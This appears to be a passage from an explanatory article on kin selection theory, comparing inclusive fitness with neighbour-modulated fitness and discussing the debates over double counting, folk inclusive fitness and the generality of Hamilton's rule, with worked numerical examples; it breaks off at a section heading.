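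Hamilton's rule still gives the correct condition if relatedness is measured against local competitors, as *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) argues. Measured this way, the neighbours in Taylor's model have a relatedness of zero. The rule also works if relatedness is measured against the whole population and young are counted only after competition. In the example, the native that loses its place is the helper's own offspring one time in five, so helping lowers her fitness by 0.2. Each of her four neighbours gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, for a total of 3.2, and her relatedness to their young is 0.0625. The weighted benefit is 0.0625 × 3.2 = 0.2, which equals the cost. Slightly more effective help would evolve, and by this count it would be altruistic in the usual sense because it would lower the helper's own fitness. Taylor's conclusion that altruism cannot evolve among the breeding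 females holds only if young are counted before they compete.

The timing of help also matters. Taylor considered young that help one another just before they disperse. The condition is still b/N > c, but if each female has 10 young, 50 individuals share the benefit in a patch with five females. Selection then favours giving up 1 unit to add 6 to the group, although the helper gets back only 0.12 units. Later models change the balance in other ways, by letting generations overlap, leaving empty sites into which productive patches can expand, or having the young disperse in groups.

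## How do inclusive fitness and neighbour-modulated fitness differ?

When one animal helps another to raise extra offspring, those offspring count towards the recipient's neighbour-modulated fitness and, weighted by relatedness, towards the helper's inclusive fitness. Neighbour-modulated fitness is an individual's own fitness, including every effect that its social partners have on it. Modellers often call this "direct fitness", although other biologists use that term for the part of inclusive fitness that comes from an individual's own offspring.

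### The same selection counted twice

In the earlier population of pairs, half of the organisms carry an allele for altruism, relatedness is 0.5, and 75% of carriers but 25% of non-carriers have a carrier partner. Suppose each organism would have 1 offspring without help, and each carrier gives up 1 offspring (c = 1) to add 3 to its partner's total (b = 3).

One way to calculate the result is to add up the effects each individual receives. A carrier loses 1 offspring by helping and has a 75% chance of gaining 3, so carriers average 1 − 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring. Non-carriers average 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75, which is 0.5 fewer. Average fitness is 2, so the allele's frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 2.25 / 2 = 0.5625.

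The other way is to add up the effects that each individual causes. By helping, a carrier has 1 fewer offspring, and its partner, related to it by 0.5, has 3 more, so the inclusive-fitness effect of helping is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the variance in genetic value, 0.25, and dividing by the average number of offspring, 2, gives a rise in frequency of 0.0625, again to 0.5625.

The divisor has to be the average number of offspring. Average inclusive fitness is only 1.25, because it leaves out Hamilton's diluting effect, which here averages 0.75 offspring per individual.

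The two measures can give very different figures for the same individual:

| Individual | Share of population | Neighbour-modulated fitness | Inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier with a carrier partner | 37.5% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Carrier with a non-carrier partner | 12.5% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Non-carrier with a carrier partner | 12.5% | 4 | 1 |
| Non-carrier with a non-carrier partner | 37.5% | 1 | 1 |

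A carrier whose partner doesn't help leaves no offspring, yet its inclusive fitness is 1.5. Inclusive fitness and neighbour-modulated fitness agree only on the average difference between carriers and non-carriers, but selection on the allele depends on that difference alone.

### One regression behind both

Both calculations follow from a single regression, which Birch and Okasha use to derive Hamilton's rule. It predicts an individual's fitness, w, from its own genetic value, g, and its partner's, g′:

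w = α − cg + bg′ + e

Here α is a constant and e is the residual. The slopes −c and b are the changes in an individual's fitness associated with a unit increase in its own genetic value and in its partner's, each with the other held constant. In the pair population the equation is w = 1 − g + 3g′, which gives every figure for neighbour-modulated fitness in the table.

Substituting this into Price's equation, without the transmission term, gives

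w̄ Δḡ = −c Var(g) + b Cov(g, g′)

Since relatedness is Cov(g, g′) / Var(g), the right-hand side equals Var(g) × (rb − c), and the allele spreads if rb > c.

So far, b has been the help an individual receives, and the covariance has described how strongly carriers tend to receive it from other carriers. Covariance is symmetric, so it also describes how strongly carriers tend to give help to other carriers. If b is instead the help an individual gives, the same calculation, with the same numbers, gives inclusive fitness.

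In *Direct fitness or inclusive fitness*, Taylor, Wild and Gardner (2007) describe this step as simple re-indexing. An example from *How to Make a Kin Selection Model* (Taylor and Frank, 1996) illustrates it with helpers and recipients that belong to different classes. Suppose there are four young males for every adult female, and each male has three aunts on average. Each female then has 12 nephews on average. A modeller can add up the effects of three aunts on one male or of one female on 12 nephews, and both sums cover the same aunts and nephews.

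### When the two disagree

Taylor and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent if each copy of a gene has an equal chance of being passed on and selection is weak. Weak selection matters because it makes fitness effects approximately additive, even where the effects of larger changes in behaviour would interact. Selection in the pair population is strong, but the methods still agree exactly because the fitness effects are additive.

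Rubin explains that Birch distinguishes two conditions that inclusive fitness requires. The first is that an actor's effect on a recipient does not depend on the recipient's own genes or behaviour. The second is that the effects of different interactions add together. Neighbour-modulated fitness requires only the second.

Suppose that when both partners help, each has 1 further offspring. Carriers then average 0.75 × 4 = 3 offspring and non-carriers still average 1.75. The difference is now 1.25, but rb − c is still 0.5. The other 0.75 comes from offspring that neither partner caused alone, because they exist only if both help. A modeller can add a term for these offspring, but its size depends on how common the allele is. It is 0.75 when half the population carries the allele and 0.95 when 90% does. A carrier's inclusive fitness would then change as the allele became more common, even if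 the carrier's behaviour stayed the same.

The methods can also differ when the actor belongs to another species. A parasite's fitness may depend on how its host responds, so a biologist studying a parasite gene has to treat the host as an actor. But the host does not carry the gene and is never one of the recipients whose fitness changes the gene's frequency. Neighbour-modulated fitness can include the host's response as one more influence on the parasite, while the usual inclusive-fitness method cannot. Taylor and colleagues add that other kinds of model usually suit this case better than either method.

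### Why many modellers count by recipients

Hamilton and Maynard Smith both considered inclusive fitness easier to apply, but Birch and Okasha report that theorists have increasingly moved to neighbour-modulated fitness. One reason is that Taylor and Frank turned it into a routine procedure. The modeller writes a recipient's fitness, W, as a function of its own behaviour, y, and the average behaviour in its group, z. The effect of a slight increase in the genetic tendency to behave in this way is then proportional to

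∂W/∂y + R ∂W/∂z

The first term is the effect of changing the individual's own behaviour while the group average stays the same. The second is the effect of changing only the group average, multiplied by R, the individual's relatedness to a random member of the group (including itself). Selection favours more of the behaviour if the sum is positive and less if it is negative, so at an intermediate equilibrium the sum is zero.

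One example concerns parasites that share a host. Let y be how aggressively a parasite takes resources, and z the average aggression in its group. The parasite gets a share y/z of what the group obtains, but aggression damages the host, so in suitable units the group obtains only 1 − z. The parasite's fitness is therefore W = (y/z)(1 − z). When all the parasites behave alike, extra aggression by one of them raises its fitness at a rate of (1 − z)/z, while extra aggression by the group lowers it at a rate of 1/z. Once the group effect is weighted by relatedness, R, the two effects balance when z = 1 − R. Aggression therefore settles at 0.5 if R is 0.5, and disappears if the parasites are clones. In a large group of unrelated parasites, it rises towards 1, the level at which the group obtains nothing.

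Calculating inclusive fitness gives the same answer, but the modeller has to identify everyone a behaviour affects, including competitors who lose their places. Taylor and colleagues compare the methods in patches like those of Taylor's 1992 model, with young that help one another before some disperse. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each patch has five mothers and half the young stay, so relatedness within a patch is 0.25. Suppose also that a small increase in helping has a cost of 1 unit and a benefit of 5.

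The help creates 4 extra units of competition, so the modeller has to work out the actor's relatedness to whoever is displaced. After allowing for dispersal, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The total inclusive-fitness effect is −1 + 5 × 0.25 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.

To calculate neighbour-modulated fitness, the modeller starts with a formula for a young animal's chance of winning a breeding place, which is lower on a productive patch because the patch is more crowded. Differentiating this formula automatically reduces the benefit from 5 to 4, so the total is −1 + 4 × 0.25 = 0. Crowding therefore reduces the benefit in the neighbour-modulated calculation, whereas it reduces relatedness in the inclusive fitness calculation.

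### The argument from control

Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2007 that most biologists still preferred inclusive fitness, probably because tracing the effects of one individual's behaviour matches how they think. Those who treat organisms as agents have another reason to prefer it, because an agent can maximize only what it controls, and it does not control the help its neighbours give.

In the pair population, a carrier with a carrier partner has 3 offspring. If it stopped helping while its partner continued, it would have 4. Whatever the partner does, an individual has 1 more offspring if it doesn't help. An agent that took its partner's behaviour as given and tried to maximize its own number of offspring would therefore never help, although selection favours helping. An agent that tried to maximize its inclusive fitness would help, because its inclusive fitness falls from 1.5 to 1 if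 it stops helping.

*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) sets two conditions for a maximand, the quantity that organisms supposedly maximize. Individuals must have full control over it, and selection must favour genes that increase it. Neighbour-modulated fitness fails the first condition. Inclusive fitness also depends on things that no individual controls, such as relatedness and the population's average behaviour. Wild and West treat these as a fixed background that is the same for everyone and that a few individuals cannot noticeably change, and by "full control" they mean control over everything else.

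Rubin rejects the argument. Relatedness measures a correlation between social partners. If an organism could control that correlation, it would also control its chance of receiving help, and therefore its neighbour-modulated fitness. If the correlation is fixed in the background, an agent can use it to maximize neighbour-modulated fitness too. Helpers can expect 2.25 offspring and non-helpers 1.75, so the agent should choose to help. Rubin adds that biologists readily treat prey as maximizing fitness even though predators affect that fitness.

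Rubin's calculation gives the right answer, but only by treating an individual's choice as a sign of what its partner will do. A carrier that stopped helping would not make its partner stop, so it would gain an offspring. With inclusive fitness, an agent can hold its partner's behaviour fixed and consider only the consequences of its own. This is an advantage when effects are additive, but it leaves open whether another quantity could also serve as a maximand. The advantage is weaker when effects interact, because inclusive fitness may then depend on the allele's frequency, as in the example of mutual help.

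Birch defends inclusive fitness on different grounds, which Rubin finds less open to these objections. Suppose three mutations spread one after another. The first benefits the animal that carries it, the second makes the animal help a relative at a cost to itself, and the third reduces that cost. All three raise the animal's inclusive fitness. The second lowers the animal's own reproduction if its neighbours' behaviour is held fixed, and the other two may do nothing for the relative. Inclusive fitness therefore provides a single standard of improvement throughout the sequence. The argument applies only if adaptations evolve through many mutations of small effect.

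### Which account describes the causes?

The two measures suggest different explanations of why altruism spreads. Neighbour-modulated fitness, which counts by recipients, suggests that altruists do well because they tend to have altruistic neighbours, while inclusive fitness, which counts by actors, suggests that an altruist reproduces indirectly, through relatives that pass on the same genes. Frank argued in the 1990s that the two approaches were essentially different. Taylor and colleagues reply that this impression comes from applying them outside their normal range, for example to interactions between species.

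Within that range, no observation could favour one explanation over the other because, as Rubin points out, both rest on the same facts about who helps, who breeds and what the offspring inherit. Regression cannot be used to choose between them either, because a slope may reflect a correlation that is not causal. Wild and West therefore assume from the start that social behaviour causes the changes in fitness, and use regression only to describe them.

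Calculating inclusive fitness requires a judgement about who is acting. If one animal ends up with another's food, it may have stolen the food or received it as a gift. The same gain and loss would count as selfishness in the first case and altruism in the second. Similarly, a biologist could describe sterile workers as altruists or as the victims of a selfish queen. Rubin thinks many cases are clear in practice, since an observer can often tell whether an animal gave up its food freely or under attack.

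Counting by actors is often more practical in the field. Suppose that poorly fed females become sterile and help their well-fed relatives to breed. A breeder may carry the allele for this behaviour without showing it, because she has always had enough food. A biologist who compared how many offspring helpers and breeders have would wrongly conclude that the allele could never spread. The correct comparison is between females with and without the allele, but a biologist usually can't tell which females carry it. The biologist can instead estimate how many offspring the help adds, how many the helper gives up and how closely the females are related.

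## How is inclusive fitness miscalculated?

The most common mistake is to add an animal's effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness, to all of its own offspring, including those it has only because others helped it. E. O. Wilson defined inclusive fitness this way in his textbook *Sociobiology* (1975), and Grafen explained the error in a 1982 note, *How Not to Measure Inclusive Fitness*. Hamilton had avoided it by excluding the effects of the social environment from the count of an animal's own offspring, though biologists still disagree about how much to exclude.

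### Counting offspring twice

Suppose a rare allele makes its carriers help a full sibling. Every animal would have 2 offspring without help, and a helper gives up 1 offspring (c = 1) to add 1.5 to its sibling's total (b = 1.5). The inclusive-fitness effect of helping is 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25, so selection removes the allele.

Half the carriers have a sibling that also carries the allele and helps them in return. Carriers therefore average 2 − 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 offspring of their own, compared with 2 for the rest of the population. The help that carriers give is worth 0.75 after weighting. If a biologist adds this to the 1.75, the total becomes 2.5 and the allele appears to be spreading.

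| Method | Cost of helping | Help received | Help given, weighted by r | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-modulated fitness | −1 | +0.75 | left out | −0.25 |
| Inclusive fitness | −1 | left out | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Double counting | −1 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.5 |

Each offspring that results from help appears twice in the last row, once in the recipient's total and again in the helper's. Wild and West show that for full siblings, double counting changes the condition for altruism from ½b > c to b > c. It therefore gives the wrong answer whenever the benefit is between one and two times the cost.

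The error is harder to spot when an animal gives help and receives it at different times of life. In some birds and mammals, young adults put off breeding to help raise their parents' later offspring. When they do breed, they may have helpers of their own, which often carry the same alleles. Wild and West argue against counting this later help as a reward for having been a helper. They agree that it increases the animal's reproduction, but they credit the increase to the helpers that provide it.

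A cruder version of the error is to count all the offspring of an animal's relatives, whether or not the animal affected them. An animal's inclusive fitness would then rise whenever its sister bred, even if the two had never met.

### Dividing help by relatedness

Some biologists expected animals to divide their help among relatives in proportion to relatedness, a mistake that Dawkins includes in his list of twelve misunderstandings. Suppose an animal has 10 units of food to give away, and each unit adds 0.2 offspring to the total of whichever relative eats it. A full sibling is four times as closely related as a first cousin, so a proportional division gives the sibling 8 units and the cousin 2. The benefit weighted by relatedness is then 1.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ⅛ = 0.85, whereas giving everything to the sibling yields 2 × ½ = 1.

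The animal should therefore give each unit to the relative for which rb is highest. A unit should go to the cousin only if it would help the cousin more than four times as much as it would help the sibling, perhaps because the sibling has already eaten nearly all it can use.

### Stripping too much

In 1990 Scott Creel pointed out the opposite problem, which arises in species that cannot breed without helpers. Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, illustrate his paradox with animals that live in pairs. One member of each pair breeds, the other helps, and together they raise 2 offspring. Suppose the older one chooses its role, and the younger has to take the other role.

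If the older animal breeds, it has 2 offspring, both because of its helper, so subtracting all offspring due to help leaves it with an inclusive fitness of 0. If it helps instead, its partner has 2 more offspring, which count as 1 if the two animals are full siblings. Helping therefore seems to be the better choice, although the older animal would pass on twice as many copies of its genes by breeding.

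Creel worked from Hamilton's equations rather than his verbal definition, and subtracted the average help given per individual from everyone. In this example half of the animals add 2 offspring each, so the average is 1. A breeder then has 2 − 1 = 1 and a helper has 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, so breeding is the better choice. But subtracting a constant leaves the differences between individuals unchanged, so it would not correct the double counting in the sibling example, where carriers of the allele receive more help than other animals.

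David Queller addressed this in 1996 by applying Hamilton's rule separately to two genes, each active in only one of the roles. An allele that makes the older animal breed instead of helping gives it 2 more offspring and its partner 2 fewer, so the effect is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Once the younger animal has lost the chance to breed, an allele that makes it help adds 2 offspring to its sibling's total without further reducing its own, so the effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Selection favours both alleles, so the older animal breeds and the younger helps. Queller's method gives the right prediction but does not assign a total inclusive fitness to either animal.

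### Folk inclusive fitness

Fromhage and Jennions wanted a total for each individual, because an organism can maximize only something it has as an individual. They proposed counting all of an animal's offspring, including those it has because of help from others. If an animal has X offspring and causes relatives of relatedness r to have Y more, its "folk inclusive fitness" is X + rY. In Creel's paradox, this is 2 for the breeder and 1 for the helper. The name reflects how often textbooks and teaching materials already define inclusive fitness this way.

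Grafen had rejected this sum, and Fromhage and Jennions accept that simply comparing carriers with non-carriers gives the wrong answer. They instead compare an animal's total with what it would be if that animal alone behaved differently. In the sibling example, carriers average 2.5. A carrier that stopped helping would keep the 1 offspring it now gives up and still receive an average of 0.75 from its sibling, for a total of 2.75. Helping therefore lowers its folk inclusive fitness by 0.25, which agrees with Hamilton's rule.

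Their argument that organisms maximize this quantity concerns many genes over a long period. A single gene can spread while harming the rest of the genome. For example, an allele that gets into more than half of an animal's sperm may become common even if it makes the animal less fertile. Selection then favours alleles of other genes that suppress it. In 1977, Egbert Leigh compared this to a "parliament of genes" in which the majority combines against a member whose selfishness hurts the others.

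To represent the majority, Fromhage and Jennions imagine a "reference gene" that is rare, has the usual chance of passing to each offspring, and almost never affects its carrier. An animal's folk inclusive fitness is proportional to the number of copies of this gene that exist because of the animal. If the members of a population could raise their folk inclusive fitness by behaving differently, a rare mutation that occasionally caused the better behaviour would spread, so the population would not be stable. Fromhage and Jennions conclude that evolutionary stability requires organisms to maximize folk inclusive fitness. This assumes that suitable mutations eventually arise. Maximizing is also necessary but not sufficient for stability, since a mutation with a large effect on several relatives at once can sometimes destabilize a population whose members already maximize.

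Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues (2024) defend the same general approach in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution*. They argue that selection shapes organisms according to what individuals cause, so a concept of fitness meant to explain adaptation should describe those effects.

The best argument against stripping out any effects of help is that an animal's own traits affect how much it gains from that help. A queen bee needs large ovaries to turn her workers' food into eggs, and selection on her ovaries depends on the offspring that the workers make possible. In the University of Jyväskylä's 2019 press release about the research, *Organisms aim to maximise inclusive fitness*, Jennions said that nobody could understand a queen bee's body or behaviour in isolation from this help. He and Fromhage also point out that a modeller strips different effects for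 different traits, so the calculations for separate traits do not add up to a total for the whole animal.

### Stripping only what is unusual

Wild and West reply that Creel's paradox and similar cases arise from a misreading of Hamilton. On their account, inclusive fitness retains the average effects of the social environment and removes only the differences between an individual's social environment and the average. Average effects fall on everybody, so they give no allele an advantage. The differences have to be removed because an animal with an unusual allele tends to have relatives nearby that also carry it.

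In the sibling example, the allele is rare and the average animal receives almost no help, so nearly all the help that carriers receive is unusual, and stripping removes it. In Creel's paradox, every breeder has a helper, so stripping leaves the help in place. If an older animal becomes slightly more likely to help, it loses offspring at a rate of 2 and its partner gains them at the same rate. The effect on its inclusive fitness is proportional to −2 + 2r, which is negative unless the two are clones. Wild and West therefore predict that the older animal will breed.

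Hamilton's wording gives Wild and West's opponents some support, since he wrote of stripping "all components" due to the social environment. *The inclusive fitness controversy* also takes him to mean that the larvae a queen produces count towards the inclusive fitness of the workers that rear them. Wild and West have a stronger case when they appeal to practice. Modellers who study the sex ratio, for instance, need to know how many sons other parents produce, because a son is worth less when he faces more competition for mates. They could not do this calculation if they stripped away every effect of the neighbours.

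### The dispersal model

Wild and West's main illustration is a model of dispersal based on Taylor's 1988 work. The life cycle is the same as in his 1992 patch model, except that young leaving for a distant group may die on the way. An animal that leaves makes room for those that stay, some of which are its relatives.

Let z be the proportion of young that leave and μ the risk of dying on the way. A proportion 1 − μz of all young survive to compete, and since the population stays the same size, each survivor has an expected fitness of 1/(1 − μz). An animal that leaves when it would otherwise have stayed loses a fraction μ of this amount. The breeding success it would have had at home goes to the other competitors there, of which a fraction k = (1 − z)/(1 − μz) were born in the group. If r is the relatedness between young born in the same group, the inclusive fitness of an animal that leaves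 slightly more often than average, by an amount Δz, is

1 + (rk − μ)Δz / (1 − μz)

Selection therefore favours more dispersal if rk > μ.

Suppose each group has five breeding places and half of the competitors in each group were born there, so that r is 0.25, as in the earlier example of Taylor's patches. Suppose also that one in five animals that leave dies on the way. Measured in units of a survivor's fitness, leaving lowers an animal's own fitness by 0.2 and brings a weighted benefit of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The total is −0.075, so selection favours less dispersal.

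An animal with an allele for leaving more often tends to have groupmates with the same allele, and when they leave, they make extra room for the animal. Folk inclusive fitness adds 0.125 for this room, which raises the total from −0.075 to +0.05 and makes the allele wrongly appear to have an advantage. The groupmates would still have left the extra room if the animal alone had behaved like the average member of the population. Subtracting the 0.125 it would have gained anyway returns the total to −0.075.

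The model also shows why the calculation has to include the average social environment. When a young animal leaves, its relatives benefit only because the young compete for places, and the size of the benefit depends on how many young normally stay. Wild and West keep this ordinary competition in the calculation and subtract only the extra room created when an animal's own groupmates leave more often than average.

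### Termites and drowning children

In the most specialized termites, a queen lays eggs continuously and cannot reproduce without workers. According to Wild and West, Fromhage and colleagues used this case to argue against Hamilton's measure. If all of the queen's offspring were credited to the workers, her inclusive fitness would be zero and selection would never favour becoming a queen.

Wild and West consider a queen and a single worker, with relatedness r, that together produce f offspring. If they swapped roles, the queen would lose f offspring of her own and gain an indirect benefit of rf. The worker would gain f and lose rf. For r = ½ and f = 100, the swap would lower the queen's inclusive fitness by 50 and raise the worker's by 50, so it is better to be the queen.

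For larger colonies, they divide the benefit of each worker's help equally between that worker and the queen. This assumes that the queen has mated with only one male, so that she and her workers are equally related to her offspring. With N workers, the queen receives N of these shares and each worker receives one. In a colony of more than a million workers, a worker's inclusive fitness is less than 0.0001% of the queen's.

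Wild and West's general method assumes that selection is weak, but exchanging roles is a drastic change. They answer that termite castes probably evolved in many small steps, from ancestors whose partners differed only slightly in how much they bred. The example also distinguishes the two sides less than it seems to, because Fromhage and Jennions make the same exchange in Creel's paradox, compare the offspring lost with the weighted offspring gained, and also find that breeding is better.

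Another disputed case is a variation on Haldane's riverbank. A parent can save only one of two drowning children. The first was born without help from others, and the second would not exist without such help. Fromhage and colleagues argue that Hamilton's definition would exclude the second child from the parent's inclusive fitness and so imply that the parent should save the first, which is absurd. Wild and West agree that this would be absurd, but they treat the past help as part of the normal background. The parent then gains and loses the same amount whichever child it saves, so neither has priority.

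### Does the correction matter?

Fromhage and Jennions also argue that double counting becomes negligible for an allele that rarely affects its carriers. Wild and West disagree, because the allele's effect on its carriers' own behaviour shrinks along with the double counting. The double counting does become negligible in absolute size, but not relative to that effect.

If the allele in the sibling example makes only 1% of its carriers help, carriers lose an average of 0.01 offspring, and the help they give and the help they receive are each worth an average of 0.0075. Double counting still gives the wrong sign, since −0.01 + 0.0075 + 0.0075 = +0.005 and the correct effect is −0.0025, which supports Wild and West. But if we count only the animals that help, each loses 1 offspring, gives help worth 0.75, and has a 0.5% chance of being helped by its sibling, which is worth 0.0075. The total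 is then −0.2425, very close to the correct −0.25, as Fromhage and Jennions claim.

When fitness effects add up, the two measures rank an animal's options in the same order, because the help it receives is the same whatever it does. Wild and West see no reason to add this help and then cancel it. Fromhage and Jennions think maximizing involves comparing an animal's possible behaviours. Their definition is coherent, but it is easy to misapply in the field. A biologist who compares the folk inclusive fitness of helpers and non-helpers will count some offspring twice if helpers also tend to receive more help.

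The two sides could make different predictions when effects interact, as in games between relatives where help is worth less if both partners give it. Fromhage and Jennions say that their comparison still identifies the behaviour that evolves in the long run, provided that mutations can change one partner's behaviour without changing the other's. They also say it does not require weak selection. Wild and West object that one of the folk measure's main applications, by Garcia-Costoya and Fromhage (2021), describes groups by their population averages, and that this is justified only when selection is weak. They add that nobody has shown that the comparison always gives the same result as the inclusive-fitness effect. Fromhage and Jennions do not expect it to, because they think Hamilton's measure fails where the two differ.

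## How general is Hamilton's rule?

Some biologists hold that Hamilton's rule is always true and others that it is almost never true, largely because they define costs and benefits differently. Birch and Okasha distinguish three versions, all written rb > c:

| Version | Meaning of b and c | When the rule is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Special | Fixed effects of the behaviour on fitness | When the effects of different individuals simply add up |
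| Approximate | Effects of a slight change in the behaviour | When selection is weak and the effects of different genes on behaviour add up |
| General | Slopes of a regression fitted to the whole population | Always |

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson meant the special version of Hamilton's rule when they wrote in 2010 that it "almost never holds". The critics who replied that the rule needs no restrictive assumptions meant the general version. Birch and Okasha conclude that both claims are correct, and that neither is about the approximate version, which theorists use most.

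### When effects interact

In the earlier population of pairs, helping costs the helper 1 offspring and gives its partner 3, whatever the partner does. Relatedness is 0.5, so rb is 1.5 and the special rule correctly predicts that altruism will spread at every allele frequency.

Suppose instead that each partner loses 0.7 offspring when both help, perhaps because an animal that is busy helping cannot make full use of the help it receives. An individual's fitness is then

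w = 1 − cg + bg′ + dgg′

with c = 1, b = 3 and d = −0.7. The last term matters only when both partners carry the allele. Each then has 2.3 offspring. If only one partner helps, the helper has none and the other has 4, and if neither helps, each has 1.

In 1985 David Queller published a rule with an extra term for such interactions:

rb + r₂d > c, where r₂ = r + (1 − r)p

Here p is the allele's frequency and r₂ is the probability that a carrier's partner is also a carrier. As altruism becomes more common, more carriers live with another carrier and lose the 0.7 offspring. In this example the left-hand side equals 1.5 − 0.35(1 + p), so altruism spreads when its frequency is below about 0.43 and declines when it is above. The special rule, with b = 3 and c = 1, wrongly predicts that altruism will spread until everyone helps.

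Fitness effects sometimes interact in nature. *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (Allen, Nowak and Wilson, 2013) cites experiments in which the effects of cooperation among microbes were not additive.

### Why weak selection helps

Interactions matter much less when mutations change behaviour only slightly. Suppose animals can help at any level between 0 and 1, and the same formula gives their fitness, with the two partners' levels of helping in place of g and g′. In a population where everyone helps at 0.2, a mutant that helps at 0.21 loses 0.0114 offspring and gives its partner 0.0286 more. With a relatedness of 0.5, rb − c is 0.0029.

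These figures include the interaction with a partner that helps at the usual level. They omit only the extra loss when both partners are mutants, which lowers a mutant's fitness by 0.000035 offspring on average, about 1% of rb − c. The approximate rule ignores this loss but still gives the right direction of selection. The same approximation isn't safe for comparing an animal that helps fully with one that never helps, because the difference between them is too large.

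The approximate b and c still depend on how much the population already helps. In this example, rb − c shrinks as helping increases and reaches zero at a helping level of about 0.48, where helping stops increasing.

### Why the general rule cannot fail

Queller took a different approach in 1992. He kept the form rb > c but defined b and c as slopes in a regression, the same one that Birch and Okasha use to derive the rule:

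w = α − cg + bg′ + e

If effects add up, the slopes equal the actual effects of the behaviour. If effects interact, no choice of slopes fits every individual, and the residual, e, is the part of an individual's fitness that the equation misses. Least squares chooses α, c and b to minimize the sum of the squared residuals. At that minimum, the residuals have zero covariance with both g and g′, because otherwise a small change in one of the slopes would reduce the sum further.

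The earlier derivation from Price's equation therefore still works. The residuals could change its result only through their covariance with g, which is zero, so w̄ Δḡ equals (rb − c) Var(g) and the allele becomes more common exactly when rb > c. This holds even if the regression fits poorly. The derivation requires only that genetic values vary and that partners' values do not match perfectly, because a perfect match would make the two slopes impossible to separate.

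In the pair population with the interaction, the regression has no term for the loss when both partners help, so the loss alters both slopes:

| Allele frequency | Carriers' average offspring | Non-carriers' average offspring | Fitted c | Fitted b | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| 0.43 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 1.42 | 2.58 | −0.13 |

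The rule gives the right sign at every allele frequency, and rb − c equals the difference in average offspring between carriers and non-carriers. The consequences of helping in each kind of pair stay the same as the allele's frequency changes, but the fitted cost and benefit vary with it.

### Costs measured by changing one individual

Another way to define costs and benefits is to compare the outcome when an individual helps to the outcome if it had not helped. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, calls this the counterfactual method and shows that, unlike the regression method, it can give the wrong direction of selection.

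In the example, helping costs an animal 1 offspring if its partner doesn't help, and 4 − 2.3 = 1.7 if its partner does. The partner gains 3 offspring if it doesn't help and 2.3 if it does. At altruism's equilibrium frequency of 0.43, the average cost is 1.3 and the average benefit is 2.7. This makes rb 1.35, which is more than the cost, so by the rule altruism should keep spreading, but selection is no longer changing its frequency. The regression values there are 1.33 for the cost and 2.67 for the benefit, which make rb equal to c.

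Violations of the rule are harder to observe when mutual help brings a bonus. In one of van Veelen's examples, each partner has 3 offspring if both help and 2 if neither does. A lone helper has 0.1 and its partner has 3.1. When helpers are rare, the counterfactual cost is 1.9 and the benefit is 1.1, so the rule predicts that helping cannot spread even at a relatedness of 1. But if relatedness is 0.8, four in five helpers have a helping partner, and helpers average 2.42 offspring compared with 2 for non-helpers. Helping therefore spreads until every individual helps. The cost is then 0.1 and the benefit 2.9, so the rule correctly predicts that helping will persist. A biologist who studied the population only at this stage would find no violation.

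The choice of method also determines what a field test can show. Van Veelen discusses 12 explicit tests of Hamilton's rule that Andrew Bourke reviewed in 2014. All 12 used linear estimates of costs and benefits, which make a true violation impossible, yet 4 reported apparent ones. One likely explanation is that the general rule is exact only if r comes from the same measurements as b and c, and an estimate of r from genetic markers can differ from that value by chance, particularly in a small sample. Testing the counterfactual rule would require a statistical model that allows for interactions, because that rule can fail only when they occur.

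### Does the general rule explain anything?

Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues (2017) argue in *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions* that the general rule cannot be tested. The abstract of a Broad Institute talk, *Hamilton's rule makes no prediction and cannot be tested empirically*, describes the general rule as a relationship between regression slopes that holds for any suitable data set and is not specifically about biology. For example, if body weight replaced fitness in the regression, the covariance between weight and genetic value would still equal (rb − c) Var(g).

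As the example shows, treating the rule's coefficients as fixed can lead to wrong predictions. A biologist who measured a cost of 1.28 and a benefit of 2.72 at a frequency of 0.2 might expect altruism to spread through the whole population, but altruism would stop spreading at 0.43. The coefficients also depend on relatedness. If relatedness were 0.25 instead of 0.5 at a frequency of 0.2, the fitted cost would be 1.22 and the benefit 2.78. Birch and Okasha note that in some models, greater relatedness raises the ratio of cost to benefit so much that cooperation becomes less likely to evolve.

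Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild defended the general rule in 2011. They argued that a theorist who writes down covariances is not doing a statistical analysis, an argument included in the published reviews of van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025). They compared nature to a statistician who calculates the average effects of genes by least squares and changes gene frequencies accordingly. If b and c are meant to be such averages, we should expect them to change with the population.

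François Rousset argued in 2015 that the regression is not misspecified, meaning that it omits no terms it should contain, because its residuals are uncorrelated with its predictors. Van Veelen replies that least squares guarantees this for every regression, including one that ignores social partners. A better check is whether the residuals are uncorrelated with possible predictors that the regression omits. In the example, they are correlated with the interaction term, gg′.

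Birch and Okasha offer a more modest defence. They say that a principle can explain without predicting, and that some theorists value the general rule because it shows what otherwise very different models have in common. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the rule covers all natural selection, even where relatedness is zero. Because it is so general, it unifies many models but cannot by itself distinguish the evolution of altruism from the evolution of a non-social trait such as sharper teeth.

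Many biologists also take b and c to be causal effects, which regression slopes do not always measure. In *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, Okasha and Martens (2016) used a simple model to show that the cost of a social action measured in a hypothetical experiment can differ from the regression cost. They explored whether R. A. Fisher's concept of the average effect of a gene substitution could restore a causal meaning to the rule.

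The critics are right that the general rule, like the Price equation it follows from, predicts nothing without a model of a particular population. A biologist can write the result of such a model as rb > c, but still needs a reason to choose that form when the model contains interactions.

### Many exact rules

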